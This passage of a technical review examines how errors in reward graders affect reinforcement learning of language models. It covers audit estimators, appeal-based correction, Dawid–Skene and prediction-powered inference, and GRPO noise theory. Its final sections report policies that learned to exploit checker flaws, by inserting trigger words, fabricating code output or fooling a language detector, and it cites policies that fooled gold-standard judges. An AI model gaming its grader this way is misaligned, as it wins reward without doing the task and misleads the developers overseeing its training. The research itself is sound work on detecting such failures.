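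The correlation of 0.53 cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from Xin, who measured it on 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). The correlation was close to zero for answers with percent signs or units written as text, and between 0.47 and 0.69 for fractions, square roots, intervals and symbolic expressions. An incomplete run with a larger model gave 0.66.

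Part of this correlation may come from differences in prompt difficulty rather than from the checker. Xin points out that pooling easy and hard prompts creates a correlation even if errors are independent within each prompt. Xin also computed the figure from the checkers' verdicts without the human labels, so the "errors" may include correct rejections of wrong answers. The figure is therefore a planning value, and an auditor with gold labels can calculate the correlation for their own pipeline.

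Drawing the audit sample at random from many prompts avoids most of the loss, because few of the sampled rollouts then share a prompt. If the sample contains whole groups, the auditor can calculate the interval by resampling prompts instead of rollouts. Ignoring such clusters can lead tests to find differences that don't exist. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 software repositories with ten tasks each. Tests that treated the tasks as independent declared at least one system better than another in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 3.5% for tests that treated each repository as one unit.

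### Appeals to a second grader

People cannot label a new sample at every training step. To track the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a random fraction q of a rule-based checker's rejections to TinyV, the small language-model verifier that Xu and colleagues trained. If TinyV overturns k of these appeals, about k/q of all the rejections were mistakes. With A acceptances, the estimated false-negative rate is

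$$\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}=\frac{k/q}{k/q+A}$$

Suppose the checker accepts 300 rollouts and rejects 700. The pipeline sends 70 of the rejections, a fraction of 0.1, to the second grader, which overturns 5. That implies about 50 false negatives and a rate of 50 / (300 + 50), or 14%. The formula in the paper's main text appears to contain a misprint. Its denominator is k, the number of overturned rejections, plus two tiny constants, which would give a "rate" of 10 here. Both appendices that describe the method give the formula used in this example.

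With only five overturned appeals, the 95% interval for the overturn rate runs from 3% to 16%, which puts the false-negative rate between 7% and 27%. Cai and colleagues use batches of about this size, so they smooth the estimate over training steps by giving each new value a weight of 0.1. If the random errors are independent across steps, this reduces them about as much as averaging 19 steps would. They then use the smoothed rate to correct the policy's gradient.

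Smoothing does not correct the second grader's mistakes. If that grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, it would overturn about 35 of the 700 rejections even if the checker had made no mistakes, and the estimated false-negative rate would be 10%. If it accepts 7% of them, its false positives alone would account for all five overturned appeals. The estimator also assumes that the checker's acceptances are nearly all correct, which is reasonable for strict rules but not for a pipeline that already includes a lenient judge.

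The published appeal statistics suggest that this inflation matters. In two runs, TinyV overturned 23% and 27% of appeals, which made up 8.1% and 9.3% of all rollouts. If the stated fraction of 0.1 applied throughout, the formula would give false-negative rates of 49% and 78%, far above the 14% typical of rule-based checkers on mathematics. The checker may have been unusually strict, but TinyV may also have accepted many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that its false-positive rate is unreported.

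If the second grader's error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that the grader's acceptances are a mixture of correct and wrong responses. Let p be the share of appeals that it overturns, and let t and f be the shares of correct and wrong responses that it accepts. The share of appealed responses that are correct is then

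$$c=\frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

In the running example, the checker accepts 347 rollouts and the judge overturns 41 of the 653 rejections, so the uncorrected false-negative rate is 41 / 388, or 10.6%. This is below the true rate of 14% because the judge misses 28 correct answers and wrongly accepts only 13 incorrect ones. With the judge's rates on the rejections, t = 50% and f = 2.2%, the formula gives the correct count of 56 false negatives.

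The correction works only with error rates measured on the responses that reach the second grader. On all 1,000 rollouts, the judge accepts 92% of correct answers and 2.5% of wrong ones. Correcting with those rates gives a false-negative rate of 7.4%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate. The correction also divides by t − f, the second grader's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when J is small, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides an interval for the corrected estimate and a way to shorten it by choosing how to allocate the calibration labels.

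Acceptances can also be appealed, by sending a random fraction of them to a second grader to estimate false positives. For both rejections and acceptances, the second grader should not be a judge that the pipeline already uses, since it would mostly repeat its earlier verdicts.

### Repeated grading

A developer without any trusted labels might grade each response several times with the same model and measure how often its verdicts change. Whenever two passes disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 6% of responses, the average error rate per pass must be at least 3%. The true rate could be higher, because this method doesn't detect errors the model repeats on every pass, such as always accepting the same wrong answer.

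Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much information repeated ratings add. Seven open-weight models, under three prompt conditions, each judged 250 answers ten times, and humans labeled which answers matched the reference. On the balanced half of the benchmark, where about half of the answers were correct, the correlation between repeated ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and more ratings could not have raised this above 2.

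They also fitted a latent class model, which treats each answer's correctness as unknown and estimates it together with the judge's error rates. The standard version assumes that repeated ratings of an answer are independent given its correctness, so consistent verdicts count as evidence of accuracy. In 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, its 95% interval for the false-positive rate never contained the value calculated from human labels, and it always underestimated the total error.

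Adding a parameter for the correlation between ratings helped a good deal. On the balanced data, the 95% intervals for the false-positive rate and for the share of correct answers then contained the human-label value 90% of the time. This version needs at least five ratings per answer. Without labels, it also needs the assumption that J is positive, because a judge with negative J is indistinguishable from a good judge with the labels reversed.

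### Agreement among different graders

Using several different graders seems to solve the problem of consistent mistakes, because one grader can catch what another misses. The standard method, the Dawid–Skene model from 1979, estimates the share of correct responses and each grader's error rates from the verdicts alone. It assumes that, given whether a response is correct, the graders err independently.

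Under that assumption, verdicts from two graders vary together only because both depend on whether the response is correct. If θ is the share of correct responses, the covariance between graders 1 and 2 is

$$c_{12}=\theta(1-\theta)\,J_1J_2$$

Three graders provide three such equations. Suppose 40% of responses are correct and the graders have J values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The covariances are then 0.134 for graders 1 and 2, 0.115 for graders 1 and 3, and 0.101 for graders 2 and 3. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives θ(1 − θ)J₁², or 0.154. To separate θ from J₁, the method uses T, the average product of all three graders' deviations from their mean verdicts. As Ameur and colleagues show, T equals θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃, which leads to

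$$\frac{T^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}=\frac{(1-2\theta)^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

The sign of T shows whether θ is below or above one half. Each grader's J then follows, and the grader's overall acceptance rate can be used to find its false-positive rate. If the pipeline is one of the three graders, this estimates the noise in the reward without gold labels.

The calculation goes wrong when graders share errors, because it treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Three copies of one judge that always return the same verdict would appear perfect, however bad the judge is. Real panels show a less extreme form of this problem. All nine judges in the panel that Kohli studied were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The votes also can't show which unanimous verdicts are wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes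 that the entropy of the votes, a common measure of disagreement, is zero for a unanimous panel whether it is right or wrong.

Without independence, the data support only a range of values, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues for language models that share training data and methods. In a simulated example by Ameur and colleagues, the true success rate was 52.5% and the formula that assumes independence gave 50.2%. Allowing for the actual dependence widened the estimate to between 41% and 60%, and the amount of dependence to allow for has to come from outside the panel. As they increased the dependence in their simulations, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. The error stayed below 1 point for an estimate that used human labels for a random 10% of cases.

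A panel of judges is therefore more useful for finding possible errors than for measuring how often they occur. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted sample to find the mistakes that judges share before relying on the judges' consensus.

### Combining a small gold sample with many cheap labels

Cheap graders can still make an audit more precise. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses gold labels to correct the average verdict of a cheap grader, with no assumption about how that grader errs. Let z be the gold label and g the cheap one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate in a form equivalent to

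$$\hat\theta=\lambda\,\bar g_{\text{unlabelled}}+\left(\bar z_{\text{gold}}-\lambda\,\bar g_{\text{gold}}\right)$$

The weight λ controls how much the cheap labels count. At λ = 0 the formula is the ordinary average of the gold labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the cheap grader is biased, because its bias cancels between the two terms in g.

In the audit above, the auditor found 16 wrong answers among 400 acceptances (4%). Suppose a cheap grader flags 20 of the same 400 as wrong (5%), including 12 of the 16, and flags 5.5% of the remaining 38,400 acceptances. With λ = 1, the estimate is 5.5% + (4% − 5%), or 4.5%. The variance is lowest when λ is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 4.3% with a 95% interval of ±1.5 points, compared with ±1.9 from the 400 gold labels alone. Matching that precision with gold labels alone would take about 700. *PPI++* (2023) describes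 how to choose λ automatically. Repeating the calculation for the rejections gives the other half of the audit.

The number of gold labels saved depends on how well the cheap grader detects the pipeline's errors. If it misses those errors too, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the gold labels. The interval is then wide but still valid, whereas the agreement methods above would give a high accuracy estimate. The method requires a gold sample drawn at random from the rollouts in question. Labelling only suspicious cases would make it invalid unless the auditor reweights them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives the number of gold labels needed and warns that treating cheap labels as gold makes that number too small.

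### Repeating the estimate as the policy changes

An error rate measured on one policy's outputs may not hold for another's, even with the same grader. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an analysis of judges that graded web-browsing agents. Three judges had recall of 84–88% on the shortest third of the transcripts and 18–48% on the longest third, so an agent that takes more steps gets a different error rate. In their own partly simulated benchmark of four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same pair of error rates left biases of up to 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Random audits of each agent kept the bias below 0.3 points.

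A verifier's error rates can change during training because the policy it grades keeps changing. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that accepted 32% of wrong responses from a weak model and 83% from a strong one, though that measurement compared different models outside training. They also cite a training run on medical questions in which a weak judge graded responses against rubrics. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited to the policy, the share credited by mistake grew from 39% to 65%. They recommend measuring both error rates, or J and its uncertainty, on the policy's own rollouts at the start and end of training.

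More frequent audits are worthwhile if the pipeline contains a model that the policy might learn to exploit. In the run by Huang and colleagues where gibberish eventually earned reward, training and oracle rewards diverged only after about 450 iterations, so an audit at the start would have missed the problem. A small audit can also miss the beginning of such a change. If a new kind of false positive makes up 0.5% of acceptances, a random sample of 400 acceptances has a 13% chance of containing none.

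Ordinary 95% confidence intervals are valid for one look at a sample size fixed in advance, so checking them repeatedly as data come in makes them unreliable. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated them after each of 3,000 observations, the intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of simulations. A confidence sequence, which is a wider interval designed for continuous monitoring, did so in 99.5%. Its coverage is guaranteed only while the quantity being estimated stays constant, so it suits an audit of one frozen checkpoint. Across checkpoints, it is simpler to fix the sample size beforehand and draw a new sample each time.

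### Checking the trusted grader

All of these estimates that use gold labels inherit the errors in those labels, and even small errors matter when the rates being estimated are small. If the trusted grader mislabeled 2% of responses at random, the apparent false-positive rate of the checker and judge in the running example would rise from 2.7% to 3.9%, and the apparent false-negative rate from 7% to 9.7%. A larger sample would narrow the confidence intervals around these figures without correcting the error.

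Reference answers and human labels often contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite one study that took a model's answers that were marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison failed. In a sample of database-query problems, 62% had annotation errors. Language models used as trusted graders can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to produce responses that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as the gold standard.

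The usual check is to have two people label some of the same rollouts without seeing each other's answers, then settle the disagreements. High agreement is only partly reassuring. Xin's annotators agreed on all 200 rollouts they both labelled. Xin calls this atypical for a task with ambiguous cases and says it may reflect shared conventions or sessions that weren't separate enough. If the trusted grader is a model, people should also check its verdicts on rollouts from late in training, particularly those the pipeline accepted.

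## When do grading errors only slow training down?

A false positive pushes the policy towards a wrong response, and a false negative pushes it away from a correct one. If the errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the response is correct, their effects partly cancel over many updates. Rad and colleagues show that for such errors, the sign of J determines whether the policy improves or worsens, and the error rates otherwise affect only the speed. This is not guaranteed for systematic errors.

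### How J enters the update

GRPO makes responses with positive advantages more likely, so the policy improves on a prompt if correct rollouts get higher advantages than wrong ones on average. Let $a_+$ be the average advantage of an accepted rollout and $a_-$ that of a rejected one. The pipeline accepts a correct rollout with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so the average gap between them is

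$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{wrong}]=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(a_+-a_-)=J\,(a_+-a_-)$$

Accepted rollouts get higher advantages than rejected ones, so the gap has the same sign as J. If the pipeline accepts a share q of a large group of rollouts, the rewards have mean q and standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). An accepted rollout then has an advantage of (1 − q)/σ and a rejected one has −q/σ. These differ by 1/σ, so the gap is J/σ, as Rad and colleagues derive.

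They then work out how p, the probability of a wrong response, changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move in either direction. If J is negative, p rises towards 1, and more training makes the policy worse. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. On a prompt that it always gets wrong, learning never starts, because there are no correct rollouts to reward.

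Rad and colleagues describe noise as affecting the rate of learning but not its outcome, because every positive J leads to the same end point in this model. At a J of 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader.

The result depends on several assumptions besides random errors:

- Rewards are 0 or 1.
- The model treats each prompt separately, so what the policy learns on one prompt doesn't carry over to others.
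- Groups are large and updates are small. Smaller groups add random fluctuations, which shrink in proportion to the square root of the group size.
- Training has no KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started as.

If the error rates change during training, the formula still gives the direction of learning at each moment. A pipeline whose J turns negative late in training would therefore start to undo earlier progress.

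### What the judge adds in the running example

When 60% of rollouts are wrong, the checker alone accepts 34.7% of all rollouts, so σ is 0.476 and J/σ is 0.855 / 0.476, or 1.80. Adding the judge raises J to 0.903 but also raises σ to 0.487, so J/σ rises only to 1.85, compared with 2.04 for a perfect grader. The 7 points of extra recall therefore make initial learning about 3% faster.

The benefit changes with the policy's success rate, even if the error rates stay fixed. The table shows how much the judge changes the gap in advantage, both by the large-group formula and by an exact calculation for groups of eight:

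| Share of rollouts that are correct | Change in the gap, large groups | Change in the gap, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −13% | +3% |
| 10% | −6% | +3% |
| 40% | +3% | +4% |
| 80% | +13% | +10% |

In large groups, the judge slows learning when correct rollouts are rare, even though it raises J. The checker alone accepts so few rollouts that each accepted one gets a very large advantage, and the judge's mistaken acceptances shrink that advantage. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.65, so it shrinks less. In both calculations, the judge helps most late in training, when most rollouts are correct and false negatives are the main source of noise.

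These figures assume that the checker's false negatives are spread evenly over the prompts. Suppose instead that the 1,000 rollouts come from 125 prompts with eight rollouts each, and that all 56 false negatives fall on 14 prompts whose answers the checker cannot parse. On each of these prompts, four rollouts are correct but the checker rejects all eight, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

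The judge accepts half of the correct rollouts it reviews, so a typical group of this kind would now have two accepted rollouts and produce a gradient. On the other 111 prompts, the checker already accepts every correct rollout, so the judge can only add false positives, which lower J from 0.994 to about 0.97. The pooled J still rises from 0.855 to 0.903, as before, but the judge slightly slows learning on these 111 prompts and makes it possible on the other 14. If the policy mastered those 14 prompts, its overall accuracy would rise by 5.6 points. With the checker alone, it could gain those points only through what it learned on other prompts.

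Early in the run that Xu and colleagues examined, roughly 15% of prompts had correct rollouts but received no reward. A developer can measure this directly by counting the groups that have no accepted rollouts before the new layer and at least one correct rollout accepted after it.

### Tests with artificial errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers flipped each one with a set probability. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

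| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The collapse at a J of only −0.1 is surprisingly large. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating policy may write longer responses, which get no reward if they exceed the length limit, and that these extra false negatives lower J further. Accuracy still differed between settings when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy runs eventually catch up. The researchers take no position on where accuracy would have ended.

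The two settings with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to a prediction about late training, but that prediction implies the opposite, because the remaining error should fall as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them. The formula for the gap explains the result better. If 12.8% of the rollouts on every prompt are correct, J/σ is 1.56 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only. An exact calculation for groups of eight gives a smaller difference, 0.75 against 0.60. The gap formula also implies that false negatives do more harm once more than half of the rollouts are correct. The experiment therefore supports favoring precision on hard problems, but not in general.

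Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated more noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems from MBPP and evaluated it on 90 others. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that a program passed. Each time a prompt came up, there was a set probability that they would invert every test result for all 16 rollouts in the group. The model scored 0.487 before training. Averaged over two late evaluations, it scored 0.890 after training without noise, 0.884 with 20% noise, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%.

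Each setting had three to six runs, and the 95% interval for the difference at 20% noise is −2.9 to +1.8 points, so a loss of nearly 3 points is still possible. In a smaller test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the peak score was 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with 30% noise, from one run each.

This tolerance is probably due partly to how Plesner and colleagues added noise. Inverting a whole group reverses all its advantages, so if this happens with probability e, the average update is 1 − 2e times the clean one and keeps its direction. Most real graders make mistakes on individual responses, and such mistakes lowered the score more at the same rate. With 10% noise, the final score was 0.883 when whole groups were inverted, 0.863 when the errors affected single rollouts and 0.852 when they affected single tests, compared with 0.884 for clean training. The single-rollout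 and single-test settings had only two runs each. Another model, GLM4 9B, also scored highest with whole-group noise, but that setting had three runs and the others had only one each.

One possible reason is the effect on groups whose rollouts all deserve the same reward. Inverting every verdict in such a group leaves the rewards uniform, so the group still has no effect on the policy. But if each of 16 verdicts has a 10% chance of being wrong, the group has an 81% chance of containing at least one error. If all 16 programs are correct and the grader rejects one, that program gets an advantage of −3.87. These mistaken updates average out in the long run, but they make training less steady.

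A formatting rule also complicates the results. The noise never altered the −0.25 reward for responses without a code block, so the policy could learn to include a code block even when the test results carried no information. Plesner and colleagues could not separate this improvement in formatting from better programming.

### Why the grid of error rates does not settle precision against recall

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, using 25 combinations of false-negative and false-positive rates between 5% and 50%. They ran nearly every combination once, with the same random seed throughout. Peak scores ranged from 0.781, with both rates at 50%, to 0.906. Ten pairs of combinations differ only in which error has the higher rate. The combination with more false negatives scored higher in six pairs, lower in three and the same in one, which looks like mild evidence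 that precision matters more than recall.

The design rules out that reading. For each group, one random draw decided whether to turn every pass into a fail, and another decided whether to turn every fail into a pass. If only one of these happens, all the rollouts get the same reward and the group has no effect. If both happen, all the advantages are reversed. With a false-negative rate of a and a false-positive rate of b, the probabilities are:

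| Effect on the group's advantages | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1 − a)(1 − b) |
| Reversed | ab |
| All zero | a + b − 2ab |

Swapping a and b changes none of these probabilities, so the two settings in each pair are the same experiment, apart from a negligible effect of the formatting rule. The differences between them, which reach 2.6 points, are due to chance. Plesner and colleagues state that the grid does not establish a general preference for precision or recall. It is more useful for measuring how much single runs vary. Because of this variation, a layer that appears to add 2 points in one run may have added nothing.

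### Correcting the update for known error rates

A developer who knows a pipeline's error rates can try to undo their effect on training. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

For the checker and judge in the running example, an accepted rollout would get 1.077 and a rejected one −0.030. Correct rollouts then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The correction requires both error rates. Because it divides by J, a small J magnifies the random variation in the rewards and any error in the estimated rates.

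The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FNR. It multiplies each rollout's contribution to the update by a weight:

$$w=\begin{cases}\mathrm{FNR} & \text{if the pipeline accepts the rollout}\\ \mathrm{FNR}-1 & \text{if it rejects the rollout}\end{cases}$$

In the running example, the weights are 0.07 and −0.93. The average weight is 0.93 × 0.07 − 0.07 × 0.93 = 0 for correct rollouts and −J for wrong ones. The policy therefore learns by making wrong rollouts less likely, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities add up to one. The average update is J times the update that perfect rewards would give. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training from appeals to TinyV.

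GRPO's group normalization would cancel either correction. Each correction replaces the two possible rewards with two other numbers and still gives accepted rollouts the higher one. Subtracting the group's mean removes any constant the correction adds, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale. In a group of eight with two acceptances, for example, replacing 1 and 0 with 1.077 and −0.030 gives the same advantages as before, +1.73 and −0.58. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the normalized advantages, scaled only by a constant or a slowly changing average.

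They first tested the corrections with artificial random errors, at a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. Both corrections outperformed uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. They then deliberately gave the corrections wrong error rates. The backward correction became less effective when the rates were too high, while the forward correction performed about equally well for any assumed false-negative rate between 10% and 30%.

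For real grading errors, they trained four models on mathematics with a rule-based checker, with TinyV as the only judge, and with TinyV reviewing a random sample of the checker's rejections. The figures are average accuracy on six benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Rules | Judge alone | Rules and appeals | Rules, appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
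| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Appeals with the forward correction beat the rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals without it did worse than the rules alone for three of the four models, possibly because TinyV overturned many correct rejections. The appeals were thus of little use here as a layer that changes rewards, and the improvement came with the change to the update.

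It isn't clear how much of that improvement comes from knowing the error rate. The forward weight is the ordinary reward plus a constant (the false-negative rate minus 1). Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this constant has no average effect in the idealized update. It matters only through practical details, such as finite batches and GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Unlike the other runs, the corrected runs also drop group normalization, which may itself explain part of the gain, particularly since the assumed false-negative rate hardly affected the results. The comparison doesn't include a run with uncorrected rewards and no group normalization, which would separate the two explanations.

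### When delay becomes lasting loss

Slower learning is harmless only if training can continue until the policy catches up. Most runs have a fixed budget, so a policy that learns more slowly ends with lower accuracy. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, runs with a J of 0.3 ended 4.8 to 6.2 points below the clean runs.

The policy that Plesner and colleagues trained with 40% noise solved 75.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 81.4% for the policy trained without noise. Given 16 attempts, both solved 89.4%. These are peak scores from two runs per setting. They suggest that the noise left the policy able to find solutions but made it less reliable, as we would expect if it had simply not finished learning.

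A KL penalty makes the loss permanent even with unlimited training. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and the pull strengthens as the policy moves away. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where this pull balances the push from the rewards, which is proportional to J/σ. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability of a wrong response and $p^*$ the final one, the balance is

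$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}-\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=k\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^*(1-p^*)$$

where k is the strength of the reward updates relative to the penalty. Suppose the reference model is right 40% of the time and k is 10. A perfect grader would take the policy to 91.5% accuracy. The checker in the running example would take it to 86.6%, and the checker with the judge to 88.4%. Here the judge raises final accuracy by almost 2 points, although it makes initial learning only 3% faster. A smaller penalty would shrink the difference.

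The same grader can also help one model and harm another. With TinyV as the only judge, the three models based on Qwen improved, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% to 8.7%. Training on noisy rewards without a correction also damaged Llama's general abilities. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 60.7% to 50.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With clean rewards, neither score fell. The theory doesn't predict this kind of damage because it covers only the prompts used in training.

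Plesner and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who found that Qwen models can learn mathematics even from incorrect rewards. Results from Qwen models may therefore understate how much noise harms other models. Plesner and colleagues also cite a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang (2026), who found that noise does hurt performance.

Training can still lower accuracy when J is positive if the grading errors depend on the form of the response. Cai and colleagues tested this with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. J was therefore 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others, so the theory for random errors predicts slower learning. Instead, uncorrected training lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. In this test, the same response to the same problem always received the same verdict, so sampling it again could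 not average out the error.

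## Why can a layer with a low measured error rate still ruin training?

An error rate is an average over the responses in a sample, and training changes which responses the policy writes. Suppose a judge accepts 2% of wrong answers in an audit before training. If those errors are random, nothing the policy learns will raise that rate. But if the judge accepts every wrong answer that has a particular feature, and 2% of the wrong answers in the audit happened to have it, the policy can learn to put that feature in all its answers.

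*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if its probability depends on the task or the response, not only on whether the response is correct. The rate of such errors can change during training because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid them. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

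Rule-based checkers make many systematic errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), another audit by Xin, found that most of the mistakes were caused by trivial details, such as a full stop or a line break after the answer. A policy can learn to leave out the full stop, so this error may shrink during training. Other errors may grow even if the policy doesn't exploit the checker. Xin cites a finding that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers from stronger policies, which write their answers in more varied forms.

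### Errors added to an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues wanted a task with a perfect grader, so that they could add known errors to the grading and still measure true accuracy at every step. They chose sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, using 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. The table shows accuracy on 500 further questions.

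| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
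| Accepts any response containing a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, but when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training.

In one test, an extreme false-negative rate did not stop learning. The checker rejected every answer written in English, so it initially rejected nearly all correct answers and J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add text to its answers that made the language detector misclassify their language. Both then improved at arithmetic. False negatives do lasting damage when the policy cannot avoid them. For example, if a checker rejects every answer in one subject, the policy has nothing to learn from in that subject.

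Accepting near misses made training plateau. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer because the policy had learned to get close. Nearly all rollouts then earned the same reward, which left the policy little to learn from. OLMo also solved fewer questions when given 16 attempts at each, 70.4% compared with 75.8% before training.

The programming word caused a collapse because the policy began writing code and then making up the output, which was nearly always wrong. With the polite word, the policy kept its usual working and only added the word at the start.

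These patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They did not all hold for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already had instruction training. It never produced the programming word, so the error involving that word did no harm. But accepting near misses made its accuracy collapse unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%.

### Which errors does a policy learn to exploit?

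To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues introduced conditional advantage. This measures whether responses with a trigger are better or worse than the others by the oracle reward. If $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain trigger t, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response y would get from a perfect grader, then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

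Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, so a perfect grader gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If four rollouts contain the trigger and three of those are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4, or +0.5. If only one of those four is correct, it is −0.5.

The researchers sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing one of these phrases. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

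| Share of responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were rare or common. They appeared alongside correct working, so they spread with it until nearly every response contained one and the rewards stopped varying. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common but did little harm if they were rare. One reason may be that rarer phrases appear in fewer groups of rollouts. If rollouts are independent, a phrase with a frequency of 5.9% appears in 22% of groups of four, and one with a frequency of 12.8% appears in 42%. The policy can learn to solve the problems without the rarer phrase before that phrase spreads.

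The checker in the last row would have scored well in an audit. About 84% of the untrained model's responses were wrong and 12.8% contained the phrase, so its initial false-positive rate was at most about 15% and its J was at least 0.85. Random false positives at a rate of 50% give a J of only 0.5, but OLMo still reached 87.4% when trained with them.

Egashira and colleagues also changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer, either above or below. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because a policy that can't calculate exactly is safest aiming for the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer under a two-sided tolerance but a wrong one under a one-sided tolerance.

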